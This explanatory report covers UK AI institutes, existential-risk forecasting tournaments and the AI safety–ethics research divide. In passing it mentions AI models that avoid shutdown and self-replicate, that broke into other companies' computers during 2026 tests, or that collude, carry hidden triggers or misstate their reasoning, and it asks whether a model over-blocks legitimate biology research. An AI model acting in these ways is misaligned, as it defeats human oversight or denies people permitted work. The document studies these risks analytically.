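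The £200 million from companies consists mostly of credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's own products, which the lab cannot use to pay a virologist or buy a freezer. Providing the credits may cost the companies much less than the list price.

### Three institutes or one

The main argument for separate institutes is expertise. *Budget Bytes*, by the technology trade association techUK, calls AI biosecurity a very specific field and welcomes a specialised body as a way to secure specialist staff. Virologists may prefer to work for a director who understands virology, and they won't have to compete with security researchers and economists for the same budget.

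The institutes also need different things from the state. The economists need confidential tax records and a close relationship with the Treasury. The lab wants donations and the freedom to move as fast as a company. The AI Security Institute handles secrets, and its advertised biology post requires security clearance that usually depends on about ten years' residence in Britain, while Johnson has lived in the United States for 40 years. These differences make separate institutes convenient but not necessary, because a single institute could set different rules for different posts, as the AI Security Institute already does.

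The day-to-day work is also mostly independent. An economist studying the wages of junior accountants has little to learn from someone using AI to detect a new strain of flu.

Some questions do depend on several fields, though, such as whether Anthropic's public model is too strict in blocking most biology research tasks. The AI Security Institute can measure how much help the blocks deny to an attacker. Scientists at the lab will know how much the blocks would slow vaccine work, although the lab itself will have special access. Economists could estimate what the delay costs everyone else. If each institute reported separately, ministers would get one argument for stricter blocks and two for looser ones, with no common measure to compare them.

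An estimate of outbreak risk like Righetti's would also need all three institutes. However, the economics institute's prospectus covers productivity, jobs, trade and public finances, but not the cost of disasters. Neither new body's founding document makes anyone responsible for combining the three institutes' results.

The institutes' remits have overlaps as well as gaps. The AI Security Institute's 2025 agenda included tracking how businesses adopt AI and whether labour market changes threaten economic stability, which is now the core of the economics institute's job. The Budget also created a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The AI Security Institute already studies how AI systems escape control. Two teams may catch each other's mistakes, but each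 may also assume that the other is watching a particular danger.

The documents contain one definite plan for cooperation between the three institutes. The economics institute intends to build scenarios of AI's economic effects with the AI Security Institute, the Bank of England and the Government Office for Science. This is a sensible place to start, because the economists need to know what AI systems may soon be able to do, and the AI Security Institute already tries to predict that. The biosecurity lab's founding document mentions the AI Security Institute only as an example to follow, although both organisations will employ people who understand AI and dangerous pathogens.

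They also answer to different people. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved the AI Security Institute to his office, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. He also created an AI Taskforce there under Patrick Vallance to direct the government's whole AI strategy. The taskforce could bring the evidence together, though its announced priorities are public services and growth. Nobody brought the evidence together in 2020, when the Treasury launched its restaurant scheme without consulting Vallance, who was then the government's chief scientific adviser.

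Keeping the three institutes separate is reasonable for most of their work, as long as a named person or team is responsible for answering the questions they share. That would require a common set of threat models and a few staff who move between the institutes, and would cost very little compared with £100 million for a laboratory. A merger would make it easier to share staff and threat models, but it would also put tax records, security work and a donor-funded lab under one set of rules.

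### Dependence on the companies

All three institutes rely on companies whose products or effects they study. The AI Security Institute depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models because it has no legal power to make them hand the models over, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first letting the institute test it, although similar American bodies had access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model before release. Later that month, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cited a report that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them.

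In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also warned that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" must be realistic about how long any arrangement will last, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would not help much if the American government told companies to keep a model in the United States.

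The institute can't stop a release, even when it has access to the model. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the institute's testing had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. The minister replied that some of the images were already illegal. In a written answer two months earlier, the government had defended working closely with developers, saying that the institute's tests had found many weaknesses in their models.

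The persuasion experiment is evidence that the institute can still publish results that companies won't like. Hackenburg and colleagues reported that the share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points higher for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-3.5, a model more than two years older. They didn't need special access, because they used commercial models and open ones that anyone can download. The institute could do much more such work without a company's permission, but only once a model is publicly available, which is too late to prevent a dangerous release.

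The economics institute is in a stronger position. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have signed a statement of cooperation, and Johnson says the AI companies have not yet refused a request for data. The companies could still become less helpful if the results showed that their products were destroying jobs. The institute would then lose its data on who uses AI and for what, but it could still track employment and wages through tax records.

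Companies provide most of the biosecurity lab's resources, through credits worth up to twice its public funding at face value. The lab's task is to fight disease, not to judge the companies, so the conflict of interest is smaller than it would be at the AI Security Institute. But its scientists may hesitate to publicise a fault in a model they rely on and get for free. They will also build their methods around OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. If either company withdrew its support, the lab would have to pay for access out of its £100 million or rebuild its tools around another model.

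## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: whether experts from different fields come to agree

One way to combine the findings of different institutes is to have their specialists argue until they agree on a number. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tried something similar online with 169 people between June and October 2022. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and skilled generalist forecasters estimated the chance of human extinction and could win money by persuading each other.

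### Participants, stages and rewards

Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The experts worked on AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. The superforecasters had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions whose answers were known within two years. The organisers used the word "expert" broadly, and their 14 experts on biological risk included eight graduate students and one professor.

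*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put experts and superforecasters in separate online groups. Next they merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and participants debated again and submitted new individual forecasts. Teams also wrote up the best case for their median forecast, the cases for higher and lower ones, and their remaining disagreements. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

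The tournament could not wait until 2100 to pay the most accurate forecasters, and nobody would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit such risks badly, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. For distant questions, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict each other's forecasts and earn more the closer they get. Participants who expect the others to reason well then have a motive to reason well too. But the method can also reward people for knowing how the other participants think, and superforecasters are a small community who have often discussed forecasts with one another. The organisers also gave prizes to people whose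 written arguments persuaded others.

### What the groups estimated

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance of each outcome by 2100. For AI and pathogens, the experts are the specialists in that subject.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
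|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 3% | 0.8% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 1% | 0.01% |
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 0.85% | 1% |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.01% | 0.0018% |

For a catastrophe caused by AI, the superforecasters' median was about 2%, and the AI experts' was several times higher.

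Experts and superforecasters came closest to agreeing where there is historical data, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out. Most teams started from a base rate of roughly one natural pandemic every 300 years that kills more than 1% of humanity, which implies a 20% to 24% chance of one by 2100. Both groups lowered this figure because medicine has improved, the experts to 8% and the superforecasters to 4%. There is no such record for engineered pathogens that could wipe out humanity, and the two groups' median forecasts for that risk differed by a factor of 100.

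The experts' higher totals are hard to trace to any particular danger. They expected 3.4 biological weapons attacks by 2050 that would each kill at least 1,000 people, while the superforecasters expected 2. But for attacks that kill at least 100,000, the experts' median was zero and the superforecasters' was slightly higher. The superforecasters also expected slightly more deadly laboratory leaks. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their totals to the ways a disaster could happen. The experts may also have been thinking of a route that no question covered, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own.

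One weakness of the tournament as a method of integration is that every participant combined biology, politics and technology privately and submitted only a total. Righetti's estimate of epidemic risk, by contrast, lists its factors, so a biologist who disagrees can point to the laboratory success rate and propose a different figure.

### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views.

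The pathogen figures in the table are poor evidence on this point because participants did not debate those questions. The organisers feared that a debate would spread dangerous ideas, so they asked about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens only in private surveys before and after the tournament. The two groups' medians for extinction from an engineered pathogen moved further apart between the surveys, but only seven of the 14 biological-risk experts answered the second one.

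On AI, though, the two groups did argue at length, and their failure to converge is puzzling in theory. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* sets out a result by the mathematician Robert Aumann. If rational people start with the same probabilities, and all know each other's current estimates and that the others are rational, those estimates must be the same. A rational forecaster treats a rational colleague's very different estimate as evidence and adjusts their own.

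The condition about starting points does a lot of work. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, can be written as

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely that evidence would be if a catastrophe were coming than if it were not. Suppose one person starts at 25% and another at 0.1%, and both accept a finding with a strength of ten. The first moves to 77% and the second to 1%. Although they agree about the evidence, the gap between them grows from 25 to 76 percentage points. The second person would need evidence with a strength of 333 to move from 0.1% to 25%, where the first person started.

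Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues favour the explanation that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so when their forecasts were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other participants were. The first finding is weak support, because an unbiased forecaster who expects the danger to come late in the century would make the same forecasts. Their misjudgement of other participants' views is harder to explain without bias.

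How the organisers recruited participants probably explains part of the initial gap. They recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* invited anyone interested to fill in a form about their views on the subject. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. During the tournament, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. Selection does not by itself explain why the people who stayed would not change their minds, unless it favoured people who had already made them up, which it may have done. An employee of the institute commented below the announcement that most of the experts already had considered views.

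Differences in knowledge could have the same effect. The 2025 survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were the least concerned. The arguments may persuade people who study them, or the people who study them may mostly be those who were already worried.

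Participants often blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions. The organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. McCluskey would have preferred to focus on when AI would become dangerous and how suddenly. Other participants complained about comment threads among anonymous usernames, where a reply could take more than a week. If the format was the main problem, a longer debate on AI alone should have brought people's views closer together.

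### Sceptics and the concerned

The institute arranged such a debate in April and May 2023, and describes it in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. This one involved 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The institute found the concerned participants through the effective altruism movement and the staff of Open Philanthropy, the project's funder. The two groups read, wrote and talked by video for eight weeks. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

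Each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well. Yet the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, though not necessarily because of what the sceptics said. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to notice AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

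This is fairly strong evidence against the complaint that participants had too little time. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, accepts that a critic could always ask for more hours, but he sees no sign that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

Participants also searched for cruxes, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A yes would raise the sceptics' estimate from about 0.1% to 1%, but they gave that answer only about a 1% chance, so they did not expect to change their estimate. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants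 from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Faster progress in most AI abilities, or larger economic effects, would reduce the disagreement between the groups even less.

Much of the disagreement concerned timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. When the institute asked about the risk of extinction, a huge fall in population or very low human well-being over the next thousand years, the sceptics put it at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.

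Each side also distrusted the other's kind of evidence. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly. They doubted arguments that needed several theoretical steps and wanted to see a dangerous ability demonstrated. The concerned group started from the fact that humans drove many large mammals extinct on most continents, and reasoned that a more intelligent newcomer is dangerous to those already there. A computer scientist cannot settle which starting point is the better guide by running another benchmark. In the original tournament, people who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which suggests that general views about how fragile the world is affect all three estimates.

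Other adversarial collaborations have done somewhat better. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scientists who had taken part in one said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Scientists who disagree about memory, for instance, can design an experiment together and look at the result, whereas the AI groups had to argue about events that might happen decades later.

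They may still have disagreed less about policy than about the probabilities. Several sceptics said that even a risk of 1% or less was alarmingly high. One saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity than to a 25% chance.

### Checking the forecasts

Events have since settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, counting each part of a multi-part question separately. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the results with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

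| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts were less wrong, but these four results are not independent successes, because anyone who expected language models to improve quickly would have done well on all of them.

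The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, but there their forecasts were less accurate. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters said 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot from the technologies they study, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

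Across all the settled questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Neither group beat a simple forecast that nothing would change, or one that extended the existing trend. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried about extinction than the rest, so an official cannot use the scores to decide which group to trust about 2100. More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will by then say that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

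### Biosecurity experts on AI-enabled epidemics

In its 2025 survey on AI and epidemics, the institute asked about conditions that could be checked within a few years. The table shows the experts' estimates of the risk of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 alongside what has happened to each condition since.

| Condition | Median expert's yearly risk | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 0.3% | |
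| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% | OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to complete a demanding laboratory task | 1.25% | In Active Site's 2025 trial, 18% of novices with AI produced a harmless virus |
| The same, but companies guard their models and the law requires screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | Anthropic's public model now blocks most biology research tasks, which meets only part of this condition |

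After o3 met the virology condition, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a similar epidemic in 2028. Their median estimate was still 0.3%, below the 1.5% that experts had forecast if AI met that condition. The panels were different, so the comparison is loose. The estimate may have stayed low because people who imagine an AI system that beats virologists picture one that is impressive in every other way too. The test seems to mean less when a real system passes it and novices still struggle in the laboratory.

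The same 77 people also predicted the results of the Active Site trial before they knew them. The virologists, who knew the most about the laboratory work, were the least accurate. Their median forecast was that 30% of novices with only the internet and 40% of those with AI would finish the core tasks. Superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%, and the biosecurity experts' forecasts were between those of the other two groups. The actual figures were about 7% and 5%. The size of the difference between groups is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists. Perhaps they overestimated the novices because people who do such work every day forget how hard it was to learn.

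Three months later, the institute told them the results, showed them each other's forecasts and asked again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The middle half of the estimates had run from 0.005% to 1% in the first round, a factor of 200, and this range narrowed considerably.

So specialists from different fields can converge when they have a relevant experiment. We can't tell from the survey how much of the movement came from the trial, since some people may have moved towards the majority view. The trial was also directly relevant to one factor in the risk, the skill of novices, whereas no comparable experiment exists for whether a superintelligent AI would turn against humanity.

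### What averaging achieves and hides

When a panel disagrees, its organisers usually publish the median forecast. On the tournament's settled questions, the median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, because some people guess too high and others too low. Taking the median helps only when errors differ in this way. Both groups underestimated AI progress, so any average of their two medians would have underestimated it too.

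The wording of a question can also cause shared errors. When the institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, instead of as a percentage, their answers fell by a factor of about a million. Specialists are probably less sensitive to wording than the public, but Karger admits that nobody yet knows how to get reliable estimates of very unlikely events.

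Averaging is least helpful when a panel splits into two camps. The ordinary average of the concerned group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% is about 10%. The geometric mean, which the American reactor study used for its control rods, is about 1.5%. Few people in either group may believe either figure, yet with Jones's other baseline inputs and the correction for ten years of costs, the 10% figure would justify spending on safety and the 1.5% figure would not. The median of a combined panel depends heavily on which camp has more members, and therefore on whom the organisers invited.

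Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, objects to asking for a single probability at all, because it mixes what people know with what they do not. Lohn would ask each expert for three numbers that add up to one: C, how strongly the evidence shows that a catastrophe will happen; N, how strongly it shows that one will not; and I, for ignorance. If the expert then ignores the unknown part, the probability is

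P = C ÷ (C + N)

An expert who answers C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0 knows a great deal and puts the risk at 25%. An expert who answers C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996 also puts it at 25%, but knows almost nothing. A sceptic might answer C = 0.000001, N = 0.000999 and I = 0.999, which gives a risk of 0.1%. The last two people's estimates differ 250-fold, but both would agree that the evidence is nearly worthless. Many participants in the adversarial collaboration said that they had little confidence in forecasts of the distant future.

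Lohn's numbers are themselves opinions, and an official who learns that a disaster is almost entirely plausible and almost entirely unproven still has to choose a budget. But the numbers would help the official decide what research to fund, because they would show why two camps disagree, which a median obscures. If the camps read strong evidence differently, more research of the same kind may not help, but if both are mostly ignorant, the official can fund an experiment to produce the missing evidence, as Active Site's trial did about novices in the laboratory.

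## AI safety and AI ethics researchers: how far they work together

AI safety and AI ethics researchers both study how AI can harm people, but they rarely engage with each other's arguments at length, as the sceptics and the people concerned about AI did for eight weeks in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate. Safety researchers work mainly on keeping capable AI systems under control and preventing severe harm, while ethics researchers work mainly on fairness, accountability and the harm that AI systems do now. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) writes that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson assumed until 2022 that the two names meant much the same thing, and then learned that the communities "despise each other". Häggström, a mathematician who writes mostly on the safety side, thinks this is exaggerated but not baseless.

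### Two accounts of what goes wrong

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to thinkers such as Nick Bostrom, who warned about superintelligent machines. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such worries into technical questions, such as how to stop a system from earning a high score without doing the intended job. AI ethics draws on applied ethics and social studies of technology, and it grew quickly once systems in everyday use began to cause documented harm.

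If a bank's model turns down too many good applicants from one district, a safety researcher would tend to say that the designers gave the model the wrong objective and look for a better one. An ethics researcher would tend to say that the model learned from decades of unequal lending, and might propose a right of appeal or tell the bank not to use a model at all. Both could be right about the cause, and the bank might need both remedies.

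The two groups disagree mostly about priorities. Many ethics researchers argue that talk of extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms, many of them in marginalised groups. Safety researchers answer that nobody can learn from a disaster that ends humanity, so precautions have to come before the evidence is complete. Roytburg and Miller add a complaint from the engineering side that programmers often can't tell from calls for justice or inclusivity what they should change.

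The strength of the ethics researchers' complaint depends partly on whether the extreme danger is real. Häggström's case that it is real rests on three claims: machines can become far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control, this could happen fairly soon, and without great care their goals would differ from ours. He says that ethics researchers who dismiss the danger rarely explain what is wrong with these arguments. But *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites ethics research that does explain, arguing that people who fear losing control credit AI systems with abilities the systems often lack. That objection fitted earlier systems better than the models that broke into other companies' computers during tests in 2026. The break-ins don't show how likely a takeover is, though, and forecasters who debated the question in 2023 still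 disagreed widely afterwards.

There is little evidence on whether attention to AI safety takes attention and resources away from AI ethics, and what exists suggests the opposite. Häggström cites a study by Grunewald that tracked several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics after two open letters put the risk of extinction from AI in the news in spring 2023. Attention and resources for AI ethics grew over the rest of that year, but interest in every aspect of AI was growing at the time, so the letters may not have been the cause. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first heard about safety concerns were more supportive of work on ethics problems.

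Ethics researchers could still have lost influence. In a hypothetical example, combined funding for the two fields rises from $100 million to $200 million, while the ethics share falls from a half to a third. Ethics researchers gain about $17 million but have less say in what the public and politicians hear about AI.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to measure how much the communities work together. They collected 102,329 papers that twelve AI conferences published between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model also judged relevant, which left 6,442. Each paper then got a score:

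score = safety keywords ÷ (safety keywords + ethics keywords)

A score of 1 means pure safety, 0 means pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. A person's score comes from the same calculation over all of their papers. The co-author network includes only people with at least two papers.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
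| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

Half of the people in the network are classed as mixed, meaning that their papers cover both safety and ethics, which fits badly with the idea of two separate communities. But the category is loose, because a single ethics keyword is enough to put someone in it, even after a career of safety papers.

Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, measured here as the share of co-author links that join two people from the same community. It was 83.1% for the whole network, 73.5% for safety researchers' links and 68.2% for ethics researchers' links. The overall figure is higher than the other two because a link between the two communities lowers both communities' rates but counts only once in the total.

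Roytburg and Miller's scoring rule can't support their description of the 83.1% as collaborations between people who focus exclusively on safety or on ethics. A joint paper's keywords count towards both co-authors' scores, so one can't be pure safety while the other is pure ethics. The 16.9% of links that cross the divide must therefore involve authors with mixed scores, whom Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned to the side they lean towards.

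To check whether chance could explain the pattern, the study compared the real network with two null models, which are artificial versions of the network with no preference for one's own community. In the first, everyone keeps their co-authors, but a computer assigns the safety and ethics labels at random. In the second, everyone keeps their label and their number of co-authors, but the computer redraws who works with whom. The computer repeats each procedure 1,000 times. If the communities are about equal in size, roughly half of the links in a shuffled network will fall within a community. Chance could not plausibly explain the observed share of 83.1% under either model.

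The comparison still overstates the divide, because co-authors share the keywords of every paper they write together. This makes their labels more alike whatever their preferences, and the random networks lack this effect. A fairer test would label each person using only the papers they wrote without the co-author in question.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many co-authorship steps separate researchers. Two people are one step apart if they have written together, and two steps apart if they only have a co-author in common. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. (The share of links that cross the divide is also 16.9%, by coincidence.) So the divide removes about a fifth of the connections that would otherwise exist within five steps. But nearly four in five pairs are out of reach even with random labels,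 so most of the distance between safety and ethics researchers comes from the field being large and thinly connected.

The most alarming finding is how many of the shortest paths from safety researchers to ethics researchers run through the authors with the most co-authors, as the next table shows.

| Best-connected authors | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
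| Top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields is fragile because it depends on a small elite. (Their abstract attributes the 88.1% to 5% of papers, but the results count authors.) The comparison with shuffled labels suggests that AI research as a whole depends on a few prolific people, and that the link between safety and ethics depends on them only slightly more. Two randomly chosen groups of researchers in this network would depend on the top 5% almost as heavily, at 86.4%. Removing the 100 best-connected authors cuts the top 1%'s share of the paths to zero, whether the labels are real or random.

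### What the papers discuss

Co-authorship doesn't measure every kind of influence, because researchers can use another field's work without meeting anyone in it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore looked at what papers discuss. They gathered 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they added preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They distinguish four ways of handling the divide between the two fields.

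| Way of handling the divide | What it involves | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Leaving the other field's positions alone | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Setting both fields' concerns side by side without examining their disagreements | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | Working on a shared problem while stating the disagreements openly | 1.2% | 2.1% |
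| Radical confrontation | Trying to discredit the other field | 1.5% | 0.3% |

An AI model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it engages with the other field and one for how far it combines the two fields' ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves. Their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their scores, so the higher figures aren't an independent check.

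Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but they count 95.4% of papers as disengaged based only on low scores. Someone who writes about noisy sensor data has no reason to discuss discrimination, so a low score doesn't show a refusal. A similar count for two other neighbouring fields, such as cardiology and cancer research, would help show whether 95% is unusual.

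Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field. This fits Häggström's impression that calls for the other side to be quiet come mostly from ethics researchers. But three-fifths of safety papers never mention ethics research, and the safety community has more money and public attention, so it can ignore its critics with little consequence.

When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by subject, they found many problems that only one field studies and several that both do.

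| Mostly ethics | Both | Mostly safety |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to challenge an automated decision | Explaining how a model reaches its answers | Hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour |
| Facial recognition | Unreliable benchmarks | Outsiders who tamper with a system's reward signal |
| Software that manages workers | Weak governance | AI systems that collude |
| Data collected without consent | Malicious use | Written reasoning that misstates how a model reached its answer |

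Researchers working on the same problem may want different things. An ethics researcher who works on explanations may want a rejected loan applicant to learn what to change before applying again. A safety researcher may want an engineer to see inside the model and notice dangerous behaviour. The applicant and the engineer need different explanations, because the applicant can't use a map of the model's internal circuits and an engineer looking for deception learns little from a letter about the applicant's income.

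Researchers in the two fields engage with each other most directly on human values. About 30% of bridging papers and 30% of confrontational papers discuss moral reasoning as a remedy, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Safety researchers have methods for training a model to follow people's preferences, and ethics researchers ask whose preferences those should be. Technical work on robustness, meaning a model's reliability under attack or in unfamiliar conditions, is almost completely separate. A fifth of disengaged papers cover it, but none of the 59 bridging papers do.

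Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, read the 163 papers that were not classed as disengaged and recorded 1,254 positions on particular risks and remedies. The papers endorsed the risk or remedy in 71% of cases, accepted it with conditions in 26%, and rejected it in only 1.4%. That is about 17 rejections, fewer than one for each of the 32 confrontational papers. The hostility seems to be more about framing and priorities than about whether a given problem exists. Nobody checked these codings against an independent human reading, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

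### Studying people or testing models

The communities also differ in the evidence they use. Ethics researchers have a longer tradition of interviewing people affected by AI systems, while safety researchers mostly test the systems themselves. Bo and colleagues surveyed members of both communities on their views of research with human participants. The 93 respondents included 32 technical researchers, 25 governance specialists, 10 specialists in normative questions such as ethics, and 26 sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it.

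Respondents rated how often they carried out different kinds of human research and how useful they would find them, both on scales from 0 to 4. In every discipline and for every kind of study, the usefulness ratings were higher than the practice ratings. The size of this gap means little, because one scale measures frequency and the other opinion, and it is easy to say that more research would be useful. Comparisons between groups are more reliable. Sociotechnical researchers did more human research than technical and governance researchers, and also wanted to do more. Respondents generally preferred studies in everyday settings to laboratory studies.

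Technical researchers worked across disciplines significantly less than sociotechnical or governance researchers did, but they valued human research methods only somewhat less. One part of the survey asked respondents to judge how useful different methods would be for studying four risks, including human extinction and the loss of skills through reliance on AI. Sociotechnical researchers rated human methods 0.74 points above alternatives such as automated benchmarks. Technical researchers also preferred human methods, but by 0.32 points less. The preference weakened in all groups when a risk was minor or lay in the future, which is reasonable for future risks because there are no victims to interview yet.

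The main obstacles were lack of time and lack of funding, which averaged 2.6 and 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 4. Worries about careers or publication averaged about 1. After losing a grant, one interviewee gave up a planned $300,000 study of how people's brains respond to working with AI. Another said a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Lack of time and money affected all disciplines about equally, but uncertainty about which human methods to use held back sociotechnical researchers much less than the others. Several junior researchers said that supervisors had discouraged them. One woman in a theoretical group feared that colleagues would dismiss human studies as "'woman' research".

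An AI system can improve on a benchmark and still lead to more harm, as an invented example shows. A chatbot gives wrong medical advice 10% of the time, and users follow that wrong advice 30% of the time, so 3% of conversations lead to a harmful decision. The company halves the error rate to 5%, but the new version sounds so confident that users follow 70% of its wrong advice. The benchmark score improves, but harmful decisions rise to 3.5%. Something similar happened with explainable AI. Bo and colleagues point out that developers assumed explanations would help people use a model's advice well, but experiments later showed that explanations can make people rely on it too much.

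Researchers also complain that human studies can lack construct validity. One interviewee called the existing trials of people working with AI badly designed and poorly controlled, and another questioned how such studies measure trust. A user who ticks "I trust this system" may still check every answer. Technical researchers were especially doubtful about qualitative research. One thought its findings might be easier to manipulate than numbers, while a sociotechnical researcher said that careful interviews with only ten people can teach a lot. They may have different uses in mind, since ten good interviews can reveal why people follow bad advice but can't show whether 30% or 70% of users do. Interviewees said technical researchers favour uplift trials. This is probably because the trials produce a number.

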